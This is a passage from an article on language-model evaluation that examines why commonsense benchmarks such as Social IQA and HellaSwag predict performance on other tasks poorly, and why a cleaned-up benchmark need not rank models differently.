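The pattern across tasks also doesn't match the skills the benchmarks are named after. If Social IQA measured social common sense in particular, it should predict tasks about beliefs and emotions better than tasks about physical events. But across all the benchmarks, pairs from the same area correlated less than pairs from different areas. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP are predictable because they resemble the benchmarks in form, in that a model chooses the option that fits a described situation. Tasks about implied meaning depend more on the conversation and on what the speaker intends.

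Small task sets probably also contributed to the weak results. CEI has 31 items, so a score of 50% has a standard error of nine points. If the models' true abilities on the task had a standard deviation of ten points, even a benchmark that measured those abilities perfectly would correlate with the CEI scores at only about 0.74. For False Beliefs, which has 192 items, the highest possible correlation under the same assumption would be about 0.94. The three task sets that commonsense scores predicted on both measures include the two largest, Presupposition and False Beliefs. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because TRIP and SARC7 are about equally large but their results were at opposite ends of the range.

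All the scores come from the probabilities that models assign to the answer options, and the rankings could differ if the models wrote out their answers instead. The models also date from 2022 to 2024. Today's best models score so close to the maximum on HellaSwag that their ranking would depend largely on chance, even if earlier rankings did predict performance elsewhere.

### Why a cleaner benchmark need not predict better

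Researchers usually justify a repaired benchmark by showing that it contains fewer clues or fewer doubtful answers, but it can still rank models in the same order as the original. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a benchmark with a clue in its options, and 40%, 52% and 66% once the clue is removed. The second set of scores measures more accurately what each model can do, but the ranking is the same, so its correlation with the ranking on any other task is also the same.

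Repairing a benchmark can improve prediction only if the fault had put models in the wrong order, for example because some relied on the clue much more than others. This is most likely with fine-tuned models, which learn a benchmark's clues from its training items. Gevers and Daelemans tested models without such training, which may be one reason the revisions made so little difference. Repair can also make prediction worse if it removes items that measured real differences between models, or if the new format introduces its own bias, as may have happened with WinoWhat.

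A builder who claims that a revised benchmark measures common sense better therefore needs evidence from outside the benchmark, such as higher correlations with large sets of other tasks than the original had. Claims for adversarial items and pair accuracy need the same kind of evidence. All four revised benchmarks in the Antwerp study used single items, so the study did not test whether pair scores would have predicted performance on the eight tasks any better.
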